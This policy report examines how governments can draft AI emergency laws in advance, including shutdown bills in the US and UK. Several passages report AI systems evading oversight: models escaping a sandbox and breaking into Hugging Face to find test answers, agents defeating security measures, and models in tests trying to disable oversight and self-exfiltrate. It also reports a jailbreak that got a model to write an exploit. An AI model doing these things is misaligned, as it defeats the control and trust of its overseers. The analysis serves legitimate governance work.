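# Drafting AI emergency legislation before a crisis

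## What does it mean to draft an AI emergency law before the emergency?

Emergency legislation gives a government powers it does not normally have, such as closing premises, requisitioning supplies or giving orders to companies. Legislatures often pass it within days, in the middle of a crisis. A government can also have the law drafted beforehand, then enact it with conditions on its use, publish it for other legislatures to adapt, or hold it back until an emergency occurs. An AI emergency is an event in which an AI system causes severe harm or seems about to. In June 2026 the United States faced what its officials regarded as one, and it had no law written for AI emergencies.

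### The export controls of June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic, a leading American AI company, released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had heavy safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small set of organisations for defensive work on computer security. On 12 June, the company received a letter from the US Commerce Department. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to either model anywhere in the world.

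The order did not cover American users, but they lost access too. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. On 26 June a second letter allowed selected US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned on 1 July.

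The cause was a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. Amazon researchers had found one for Fable 5 and used it to make the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that exploited one. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, likened the result to a cyber weapon and said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic answered that the jailbreak had exposed only minor flaws, and later said that every other model it tested, including some much weaker ones, could write the same exploit.

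Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, in which its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) privately tells one company that it needs an export licence for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement binds immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a rule. BIS has used these letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains. They were harder to apply to a language model, because someone who types a prompt to Fable never receives the model, and BIS had advised exporters in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January 2026 to bring remote access under export control, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked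 the power. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* judged the legal backing novel and uncertain. One customer sued but dropped the case once access returned, leaving the legal question unsettled, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented the customer.

Much of the criticism concerned procedure. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) objected that officials caught by surprise had put the controls together from powers Congress had written for quite different technologies, and that Anthropic got no due process. He left open whether the controls were wise. The Democratic congressman Ted Lieu (2026) wrote in *AI is already too powerful* that Washington had improvised with a trade instrument, and had no defined risk thresholds and no step between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown.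 At a House hearing in July, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the letter and said that no rule required them to (S&P Global, 2026). The libertarian Cato Institute also took the episode as a reason for Congress to legislate. Anthropic in effect agreed. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) accepts that government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided that a statute lays down a fair and transparent process.

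Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, drew a different lesson. He said in October that Anthropic was under export controls within two hours of refusing to pull the model back, and that such controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line, as Stan (2026) reported in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*. He has a point about speed, since a purpose-built statute probably couldn't work much faster. But a statute prepared in advance could have added a stated threshold, a milder first step, a way for the company to contest the facts, and firmer legal ground, which may matter most in a worse case. The June order worked because Anthropic obeyed it while disputing it, and because the model ran on servers that Anthropic controlled. A developer that preferred to fight the order would have had respectable arguments in court.

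### How statutes and rules come into force

A bill is a proposed statute. In Britain and the United States, a member or minister introduces it, a committee examines it, the chamber amends it and votes, and a second chamber repeats much of this process. Both chambers must agree on the same text. The head of state then approves it, which is a formality in Britain, but an American president can veto the bill, and Congress needs a two-thirds vote in each house to override the veto. An ordinary bill takes months or longer. Fast-track legislation is a bill that a legislature passes in days, usually by cutting committee work and the time between votes.

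Ministers and agencies make delegated legislation under authority that a statute has already given them. They can act sooner because they do not need a new vote on a bill, but they may not go beyond what the parent statute allows, and a court can strike down a rule that does. American agencies normally publish a proposed rule, invite comments and respond to them before the rule binds anyone, but shorter procedures exist. On 15 November 2026 BIS (2026) issued an interim final rule on remote access to advanced chips, a type of rule that generally takes effect before the agency considers comments. The procedure for the June letter was shorter still, since the letter bound one company and Commerce did not publish it.

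Drafters also have to decide how much to delegate, and Bullock compares two approaches. Illinois has passed an AI safety statute that requires outside audits of AI companies but gives no agency explicit authority to write rules about them, so the scheme will depend on vague phrases such as "best practices". The Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill, would instead let the Commerce Department and its AI testing centre fill in the details by regulation. Drafters of an emergency law face a harder version of the same choice. A text that spells everything out may not fit the crisis that arrives, but the legislature has approved very little if it leaves everything to officials.

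### Four forms of preparation

A *standing emergency power* is already law when a crisis begins. Officials then have to establish that the legal condition for using it is met, decide what to order, and sign the order. In Britain, Part II of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 gives ministers a general power to make emergency regulations. But a power may not be usable just because it has been enacted. Mason's *Designing the 21st Century Wartime State* reports that many regard the British power as inadequate for a major war, and that the government did not use it during COVID-19, for reasons officials still dispute. For AI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has proposed powers to demand information from AI companies, direct their actions and restrict access to models during a crisis, according to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon. In the United States, the AI Kill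 Switch Act, which Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in the summer of 2026, would create a power of this kind.

A *template order* is an order or regulation drafted in advance for use under a statute already in force, with blanks for the company, the model, the date and the facts. In an emergency, officials fill in the blanks, check that the facts satisfy the statute, sign the order and serve it, which could take an hour. A template cannot authorize anything that its parent statute does not. If BIS had kept a draft letter on file in June, it could have sent the letter sooner, but critics would still have asked whether access to a model is an export. Britain once prepared for war in a similar way. Its War Book gave every department manuals, checklists and step-by-step instructions for matters such as evacuation and rationing, alongside emergency legislation. Mason dates the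 end of that practice to 2004.

A *standby bill* is fully drafted but has no legal force. When a crisis comes, the government must update the draft, introduce it, find the votes and obtain the head of state's signature before officials can issue orders under it. Britain had such a bill for pandemic influenza before COVID-19. Diplomats also draft treaty texts in advance. Chatham House, the London policy institute, cites an American-led amendment to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a family of refrigerant gases, which was fully drafted years before governments agreed on the Kigali Amendment in 2016.

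A *model law* is published template text that any legislature may copy or adapt. It leaves the most work to do, because somebody in each legislature has to take it up, fit it to local courts, agencies and constitutional limits, and carry it through every stage that a standby bill faces. But one text can serve many places, and critics can find its faults in advance. Legislators already borrow AI provisions from one another. Bullock notes that the Great American AI Act took some of its transparency clauses almost verbatim from a California statute, and that New York and Illinois have substantially identical ones. These are enacted laws, not templates, but they show how widely the first workable wording can spread.

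The forms can also be combined. A standby bill can have template orders attached for ministers to sign on the evening it passes, and a government that publishes its standby bill in effect offers other countries a model law.

### Triggers, sunset clauses and the policy window

The trigger is the event or finding that must exist before anyone may use an emergency power. An event, such as a number of deaths or a sum of economic damage, is fairly easy to verify but comes late. A finding, such as an official's judgement that a risk has become unacceptable, can come before the harm but is easier to stretch. The June letter rested partly on a finding. The regulation it cited concerns an unacceptable risk that goods or technology will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, but Commerce used it to shut out every foreign person. Drafters who want a tighter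 trigger have little to copy. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should set off an emergency response.

A sunset clause ends a law or power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 has one, and the Great American AI Act would renew the 2015 law. In an emergency law, the clause means that whoever wants to keep the power has to persuade the legislature to renew it, though a busy legislature can do so without much thought.

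The argument for having text ready also depends on a theory of when legislatures act. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the American political scientist John Kingdon described three mostly separate streams: problems that people notice, proposals that specialists develop, and politics, meaning public mood, elections and changes of office-holders. Occasionally a shock or a change in politics opens a policy window, a short period in which a legislature will pass measures it previously would not. Advocates then present their proposals as solutions to the current problem. They rarely have time to devise new ones, so proposals already in circulation have a large advantage.

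Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, reach a similar view from three past crises: the financial crash of 2007–08, the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 and COVID-19. Crises create opportunities that close as attention moves on, and governments do best when they can build on existing institutions and expertise. Three cases chosen for their variety cannot prove much, but Congress supplied a small example in 2026 of how such an opportunity can advance whatever bill is at hand, even a flawed one. The Republican Jay Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democratic partner for a bill overriding state AI laws. Lori Trahan joined after Anthropic announced an earlier Mythos model in April, and wrote that its ability to attack software had motivated her. Bullock calls the resulting Great American AI Act the best federal framework yet proposed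 for frontier AI, but says Congress should not pass it as written.

### Which emergencies drafters have in mind

Proposals tend to focus on the same few dangers. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing of models two days before the Commerce letter. The tests would cover cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Wilkinson and colleagues consider a wider range of dangers, including failures of AI-run power grids and the simultaneous collapse of the few AI providers on which banks and hospitals depend.

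In the case closest to June 2026, someone uses a model to carry out a severe cyberattack, finding and exploiting weaknesses in, say, a power grid. Ordering the developer to cut off access can work within hours if the model runs on the developer's own servers, but it won't recall copies that users have already downloaded.

Timing is a harder problem when AI helps someone build a biological weapon. A small group might use a model to engineer a pathogen, and restricting the model after patients reach hospitals would do little for them. A useful emergency power would have to apply earlier, based on evidence of what the model can do. Public-health law would have to deal with the outbreak.

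Loss of control means an AI system acting against the intentions of its developer or operator in a way they cannot readily stop. A limited version of this occurred when two OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while looking for the answers to a test. OpenAI disclosed the incident in July 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*. A shutdown power is the obvious response, but Somani and colleagues caution that containment may fail if a system has gained control of significant resources before anyone notices. That is a reason for a trigger that officials can use early and on incomplete evidence.

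### Authorship, upkeep, secrecy and haste

The companies that an AI emergency law would bind hold much of the knowledge needed to draft it. After the June episode, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a scale for the severity of jailbreaks, noting that governments had no agreed standard for when to act. A later statute could easily adopt that scale as its trigger, in which case the companies would have written the test for when emergency powers can be used against them.

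A pre-drafted bill is hard to keep current because AI changes so quickly. The Commerce letter named two models that were three days old. A bill drafted that spring would have had to describe them in general terms, by what they could do or by a compute threshold (a legal cut-off based on the amount or cost of computation used in training). Somebody would also have to keep checking that the description still covered the right systems.

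Officials may prefer secrecy to avoid alarming the public or showing companies how to stay just outside a definition, but it also excludes people who could find mistakes. Commerce sent its June letter in confidence, and lawyers had to guess at its legal basis for four days until Bloomberg published the text.

Lieu argues for legislating now on the grounds that an emergency is the wrong time to invent procedure. A finished draft spares a legislature that task, but it also lets members pass in one day a text that took specialists months to write, and they may have had only that day to read it.

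## Which AI emergency texts already exist, and what would they let governments do?

By early December 2026, legislators and campaigners in the United States and Britain had written several texts that would let officials shut down a dangerous AI system, but none had become law. All of them propose standing emergency powers, but until one is enacted, a complete text could serve as a standby bill for any legislature that needs to act quickly. Anthropic has reportedly given American lawmakers a draft limited to imminent, catastrophic risks (Tech Times UK, *Anthropic's AI Bill*, 2026), and the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, has published a model law.

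The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is the American bill that deals most directly with emergencies. It was introduced as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026, and its fifteen pages would add one section to the Homeland Security Act of 2002. If the current Congress ends in early January 2027 without passing the bill, it lapses and a member would have to reintroduce it.

### Whom the AI Kill Switch Act covers

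The bill gives its powers to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the part of the department that helps protect computer networks and services such as power and water. It applies to a "covered entity" that runs a "covered technology", and both definitions depend on money.

A covered technology is an AI system developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at the going US price of cloud computing. The Secretary determines that price, so a developer with its own cheap chips couldn't avoid coverage by showing that it had paid less.

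A company is a covered entity if it operates such a system or a product that incorporates one, offers the system to others through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates. The company doesn't need to have trained the model, so a large software firm that resells access to another company's model could qualify. If three companies serve the same model, the Secretary would probably have to send three orders.

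The revenue test may leave out some dangerous systems. A start-up could spend billions of dollars training a highly capable model, sell nothing for a year, and remain outside the bill for that year. The bill might also not cover a developer that only publishes its model's weights (the model's numerical parameters), since a download is not obviously a hosted service. It also exempts anyone who offers a system solely for personal, academic or non-commercial use. The Secretary could close some of these gaps, because the bill requires a new rule updating both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year afterwards.

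### What counts as an incident

The Secretary may issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. Four kinds of event qualify:

- Somebody or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something that its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
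- The system conceals a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system enters a "loss-of-control scenario", meaning that it pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

The bill's examples of loss of control include a system disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting such as a power grid, changing its own safety restrictions, subverting a monitoring mechanism, or gaining unauthorized access to its own weights.

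Only the item about deaths and damage requires any harm. An AI agent that rewrote its own permissions to pursue a goal nobody gave it would meet the definition even if an engineer noticed within a minute and nothing broke. Officials could therefore act early, but they could also use the power in response to trivial events. The main restraint is that any action they order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

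In another respect the trigger comes late, because an incident must already have happened. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a power to stop systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". In the same release, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, refers to acting when a system poses a credible risk. The bill mentions credible risk only in a passage on the technical controls that the Secretary might require companies to build. Strong evidence that a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen would not count as a covered incident.

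Lieu's office also says the bill addresses the problem behind the June export controls. That is doubtful, because Fable 5 did what Amazon's researchers asked of it, nobody reported deaths or large losses, and the researchers' work looks like the structured testing that the bill excludes. Commerce would probably still have had to rely on its export letter, and the bill doesn't forbid it from sending another.

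### What the Secretary could order

Within 90 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to issue a rule requiring covered companies to maintain working controls that let them stop inference (running a model to produce output), cut off their users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut down the system. They would also have to report a covered incident within 15 days of learning of it.

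Before issuing an emergency order, the Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the American intelligence agencies, but does not need their consent. The order may call for any of the controls just listed, and the wording allows other measures. When writing the rule, the Secretary must also consider asking companies for graduated, milder steps, such as slowing a model's output, reducing the computing power available to it, disabling one capability, or moving services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version.

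Such steps could have helped in June. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, but it might have been able to block a pattern of use if ordered to.

When making rules, the Secretary must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. The clause on emergency orders does not repeat that duty, so an official who ordered the shutdown of a model that hospitals relied on would have to consider the effect on patients when judging whether the order was proportionate.

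A company that receives an order must, as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and its telemetry, the data that records what the system did. It must also tell users and operators about the order where it can, and confirm to the Secretary that it has complied. The department must then verify compliance through an audit, inspection or other forensic check, and report to Congress, though the bill sets no deadline for the report. Preserving the weights lets investigators rerun the model to find out why it misbehaved, and lets the company restore service if the order proves mistaken. It also means that a dangerous model still exists and could be stolen.

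TJ Marlin, the chief executive of the AI security company Guardrail Technologies, supports such a law in principle but doubts how much it could stop. In Computer Weekly's *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law*, he points out that stopping an agent does not remove a foothold it has already established in a network. An American order cannot reach open or foreign copies, and a shutdown button at every major company would attract people who want to steal it or forge the order. He considers detection the real bottleneck. The 15-day reporting period supports his view, since an agent can do a great deal of damage in that time. Marlin also complains that nobody has defined who decides. The bill does name the Secretary, but it sets no time limit for the decision and offers no remedy to customers hurt by a false alarm.

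### Appeals, fines and the missing end date

A company has 48 hours after an order to petition the Secretary for reconsideration, and the order stays in force in the meantime. The Secretary then has five days to decide, after which an unanswered petition counts as refused. The process therefore takes at most seven days from the order.

The company may also ask the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia Circuit to review the order. It must file within 60 days but need not petition the Secretary first. The bill does not stop the court from suspending the order while it hears the case. The bill gives customers no right of petition, even if their businesses depend on the model.

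The Secretary can fine a company up to $2 million a day for an ordinary breach, such as failing to maintain a shutdown control, and up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. Both fines require notice and an opportunity for a hearing. A company at the revenue threshold takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the higher fine would soon ruin it. A company with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day, and might well pay $20 million a day for some time if a shutdown would cost it more. The Attorney General's power to ask a district court to order compliance would probably be more useful against a company of that size.

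One clause could undo much of this, though the sponsors are unlikely to have intended that. The bill forgives a violation that results from a "technical defect" if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it, and this covers emergency orders as well as routine rules. If a company's shutdown control failed on the day of an emergency order, the company could repair it three weeks later and argue that it had never violated the law.

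The bill also sets no end date for an order. The Secretary need not review or renew it, or lift it once the danger has passed, and the company can no longer go to court after 60 days. If the company fixed the fault in the fourth month, it could ask the Secretary to lift the order, but the Secretary would not have to answer. The power itself has no sunset clause either.

The July version of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a broader frontier AI bill led by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, put a time limit on every emergency order. According to the Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a provisional order expired after 45 days and a final one after 90, and officials could renew a final order only if they made a new finding. Each order had to state the conditions for lifting it, and the developer could get a fast hearing at which the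 government had to justify its decision. Trahan has since revised the bill, but Congress could add similar terms to the AI Kill Switch Act in about a page.

### The OpenAI incident and the testing exclusion

The OpenAI incident of July 2026 is a good test of the bill's trigger. Computer Weekly reports that two of the company's models left their sandbox, an isolated test environment, and combined several vulnerabilities, including one previously unknown, to search Hugging Face for answers. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented", according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

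Lieu and Moran introduced their bill days after OpenAI disclosed this, and they cited the incident as a reason for it in their announcement. The text on Lieu's website has a drafting stamp dated 13 July, before the disclosure. The sponsors evidently had most of a bill ready when the incident created an opportunity to introduce it, which may be why the text fits the incident badly.

An incident is covered only if it occurs "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill defines red-teaming as structured testing in a controlled environment that simulates real conditions and uses adversarial methods to look for flaws, but it does not define "other structured testing".

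OpenAI could argue that the bill does not cover the incident, since its models were taking a test throughout and attacked Hugging Face only because of that test. The test would not have to count as red-teaming, because the exclusion also covers "other structured testing". Those words must add something to red-teaming, and an exam that a company runs in a sandbox is the obvious candidate. The exclusion makes no exception for a test that goes wrong. If this argument is right, the Secretary could not have issued an order over the break-in, and the bill would not have required OpenAI to report it.

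The government could answer that the exclusion covers only what happens within a test, and that this test took place in the sandbox. Red-teaming requires a controlled environment, and courts often read a general phrase in light of the specific one before it, so "other structured testing" should require a controlled environment too. Once the models reached Hugging Face's computers, nobody controlled the environment, and Hugging Face had not agreed to take part, so the break-in happened outside testing.

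The government would still have to show that the break-in was one of the four kinds of incident. Unless losses reached $100 million, the most likely kind is loss of control, which requires the model to pursue a goal that its developer did not intend. OpenAI presumably wanted its models to pass the test, so its lawyers could argue that the models pursued the intended goal in a way OpenAI did not intend. The government could reply that stealing the answers is a different goal from solving the problems. It could add that a model that leaves its sandbox has overridden a safety restriction without permission, which closely resembles one of the bill's examples.

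The government's argument is stronger. On OpenAI's reading, a laboratory could put almost any escape outside the law by calling the work a test, which would defeat the bill's purpose. But OpenAI's reading is reasonable, so an official deciding whether to sign an order in an emergency would face the kind of legal doubt that surrounded the June letter.

California's government refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. Under the government's reading, dozens of these incidents may have met the trigger, but under OpenAI's, perhaps none of them would count.

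Some exclusion is reasonable, because without one a company would have to report every time its testers provoked a model into misbehaving, and it might respond by testing less. But the clause also excludes some of the best early evidence. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on AI risk, supported the bill by citing controlled tests in which models tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers. The Secretary could not issue an order based on those tests. The sponsors could at least cover escapes by adding a sentence that ends the exclusion when a system acts without permission on a computer outside the test environment.

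### Two British texts

In May 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to the UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already going through Parliament. According to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*, it would let the Secretary of State shut down datacentres as well as AI systems if AI posed a "catastrophic risk" to lives, essential services or national security.

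The amendment would let officials act on a risk without waiting for an incident. It covers both people who use AI as a weapon and systems that escape control. This makes it a better fit than the AI Kill Switch Act for an emergency in which an attacker uses a model that follows instructions, though a minister would have to judge what counts as catastrophic.

Shutting down a datacentre works no matter who built the model. If criminals ran a downloaded model on rented servers in Britain, its developer would have no way to switch it off, but the datacentre's owner would. However, a shutdown may also cut off many unrelated customers who use the same site, and a British order would not stop a model running on servers abroad.

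Datacentre operators would have to install the equipment needed to carry out an order and hold regular emergency exercises. The government would give them as much notice as possible so that they could challenge the decision in the High Court, though in a fast-moving cyberattack they might get very little notice. After an incident, an operator would have to reduce the risk and introduce monitoring before it could resume work.

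Eleven MPs backed the amendment, including the former Conservative science minister George Freeman and Labour's John McDonnell. The government had not endorsed it as of May, and the bill was still before Parliament in late July.

ControlAI, the campaign group that supported Sobel, has also published a complete draft statute, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. The bill would ban the development of artificial superintelligence in Britain. It defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage national security because it can defeat or get around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. The ban is the bill's main purpose, but clause 29 contains an emergency power that a legislature could adopt without the ban.

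Clause 29 would let the Home Secretary issue an emergency direction based on what a model can do, even if the company has broken no law and no incident has occurred. The draft lists four "precursor skills": attacking computer systems, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. The Home Secretary would have to reasonably believe that one of these skills has reached, or is approaching, a level that poses a material risk to national security, and that the direction is necessary to prevent or limit that risk.

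A direction could require a company to stop or change an activity, restrict its use of systems or computing power, or take any other step that the Home Secretary considers necessary and proportionate. It must set out the evidence behind it and last no longer than six months. The Home Secretary could renew it for up to six months at a time, after reviewing it and giving Parliament a statement of reasons. Before issuing or renewing a direction, the Home Secretary must consider whether a less restrictive measure would be enough. A person who disobeyed a direction without reasonable excuse could go to prison for up to two years.

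These limits are tighter than those in the American bill, but the trigger is much looser. In 2026, a minister might reasonably have thought that the cyberattack capabilities of several commercial models were "approaching" a material risk. The draft also provides no appeal against a direction, so a company would have to rely on judicial review, the general procedure British courts use to check whether officials acted lawfully.

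Besides the emergency direction, the draft provides for two kinds of notice. A suspension notice stops an activity that breaches the statute, or is likely to, and that could contribute to superintelligence. It can last for any length of time. A preservation notice forbids a company to delete or alter data and equipment. Under the draft, the Home Secretary decides whether to require preservation, whereas the American bill makes it automatic. If someone is convicted of developing superintelligence, a court would normally have to order that the model's weights be destroyed.

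Under the draft, the Home Secretary would also have to prepare plans within six months of enactment for issuing notices quickly, coordinating the police and the armed forces, and keeping government running. Officials would rehearse the plans at least every six months. Parliament would receive a summary that left out sensitive material, while its Intelligence and Security Committee could see the plans in full.

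As a standby bill, though, this text has serious faults. It would take effect three months after enactment, and the emergency power would not work until ministers had also made regulations describing the precursor skills, so passing it on the first day of a crisis would give the Home Secretary no power to use that day. Some cross-references are also wrong. For example, the penalty for ignoring the rules on AI training refers to a subsection about reviewing a government assessment, but the offence is two subsections later. A parliamentary drafter could correct these mistakes in an afternoon, but members voting in haste might not notice them. The document has no sponsor's name or bill number.

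### The SAFE AI Act

On 19 November 2026, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act (SAFE AI Act). The bill would require safety frameworks and incident reports from frontier developers. Jacobs describes "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the legal text.

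About two weeks later they had a discussion draft, a full text that sponsors circulate for comment, usually before introducing a bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Secretary of Commerce block the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. It would also allow Commerce's AI testing centre to limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities.

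The Secretary of Commerce could use the emergency power to order a halt almost immediately after enactment, while most other measures would wait 18 months. Hashim and colleagues regard that delay as the bill's biggest problem, given the pace of AI. The delay also means that for more than a year the Secretary could stop a model without the safety standards and resident evaluators that might show when to do so. Still, a Congress worried about the next few months could reasonably enact the emergency clause first.

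Two other bills would also give the government power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act, from the Democratic senator Adam Schiff, would require developers to get approval before they release an advanced model. The revised FRONTIER Act relies on outside verification organisations and sets no binding federal safety standards. Like the SAFE AI Act, both would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, whereas the AI Kill Switch Act would give that role to Homeland Security. If Congress passed the AI Kill Switch Act and one of the others, it would have to say which department's order prevails. None of the three Commerce bills overrides stronger state laws, so a company could also receive an order from a state.

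### California's recommendations

California could be the first state to issue an AI emergency text. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned proposals through *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026), which cites AI agents that worked to defeat companies' security measures and apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI. The order also notes that 32 of the world's 50 leading private AI companies are in California, which would give a state emergency power unusual reach. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that the order revived the idea of a "kill switch" that Newsom had vetoed in 2024, so a rejected proposal can evidently return after a run of incidents.

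California published a report with its recommendations on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the recommendations would require companies to develop containment protocols for shutting down their own models and to have those protocols verified. They would also let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input. The Government Operations Agency wrote the report with advice from four outside experts and the state's Office of Emergency Services.

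Pairing the shutdown power with a verified protocol is sensible, since an order achieves little if the company has never tried to carry one out. The trigger for using the power is less clear. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a commentary written for risk managers, notes that California's "emergency" and the SAFE AI Act's "serious and immediate danger" are both standards of judgement, with no stated measure of what would meet them. That criticism relies on the public summaries. Charlie Bullock, who criticised the June controls, praised the full report for its detailed guidance on shutdown powers. Still, a trigger based on judgement leaves courts and expiry dates with a larger role in limiting the power.

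The recommendations have no legal force. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January 2027, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). AVERI, a nonprofit that works on outside audits of AI companies, urged Newsom to act sooner by calling a special session or using his existing powers.

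### The texts compared

The AI Kill Switch Act and the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill are full drafts that a legislature could vote on this week, and Sobel's amendment is ready to insert in a bill. The SAFE AI Act has moved from an outline to a discussion draft, and the table gives its terms as its sponsors and Hashim and colleagues describe them. California has only recommendations and no draft bill yet.

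| Text | Form and status | Trigger | Who decides | Powers | Review | Expiry of an order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (US) | Full draft; introduced 23 July 2026 | A covered incident has occurred outside structured testing | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence | Restrict access, stop inference, shut down; company must preserve weights | Petition within 48 hours, order stays in force; D.C. Circuit within 60 days | None |
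| Sobel amendment (UK) | Amendment to a government bill; government had not endorsed it in May 2026 | Catastrophic risk to lives, essential services or national security | Secretary of State | Shut down AI systems or datacentres | High Court | No fixed period reported; operator must reduce the risk and add monitoring before it resumes |
| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill (UK) | Full draft published by ControlAI; no sponsor named | A listed skill has reached, or is approaching, a level that poses a material risk to national security | Home Secretary | Stop or change activities, restrict systems and computing power, other proportionate steps | No special appeal; ordinary judicial review | Six months, renewable with a statement to Parliament |
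| SAFE AI Act (US) | Outline on 19 November 2026; discussion draft by 4 December | "Serious and immediate danger" | Secretary of Commerce | Halt dangerous models | Sponsors promise due process | Sponsors' announcement gives none |
| California recommendations | Policy report of 18 November 2026; legislation promised for January 2027 | "Emergency", undefined in the governor's announcement | The state; announcement names no official | Order an immediate shutdown; separate power to cap recursive self-improvement | Announcement gives none | Announcement gives none |

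## What happened when Britain had an emergency bill ready before COVID-19?

In March 2020, British officials turned a standby bill for influenza into the Coronavirus Act. This is similar to passing a prepared AI bill during an AI emergency, which no government has yet had to do. The public inquiry into the pandemic has since released the draft and many related papers, so readers can compare what officials had prepared with what Parliament passed and what ministers used.

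### Why officials wrote the flu bill

The bill came out of Exercise Cygnus, a rehearsal for a severe influenza pandemic. According to the official report, Public Health England's *Annex B* (2020), the main stage took place on 18–20 October 2016. More than 950 people took part, including staff from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish governments. The government accepted all 22 of the report's recommendations. In a statement of October 2020, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2020), ministers named the flu bill as one of the exercise's results. The bill had much the same limits as the exercise, which ministers acknowledged was not designed to consider other pandemics or to find ways of preventing widespread transmission.

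The health department led the work with the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office team that planned for emergencies. A committee of ministers set the aims of the secretariat's pandemic work in 2017, according to a Cabinet Office statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023). Swinson (2023), a senior official in the health department, describes a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board with one chair from each body. Work was still going on in June 2019 (Goulding, *Email from David Goulding regarding Pandemic Influenza Preparedness*, 2019).

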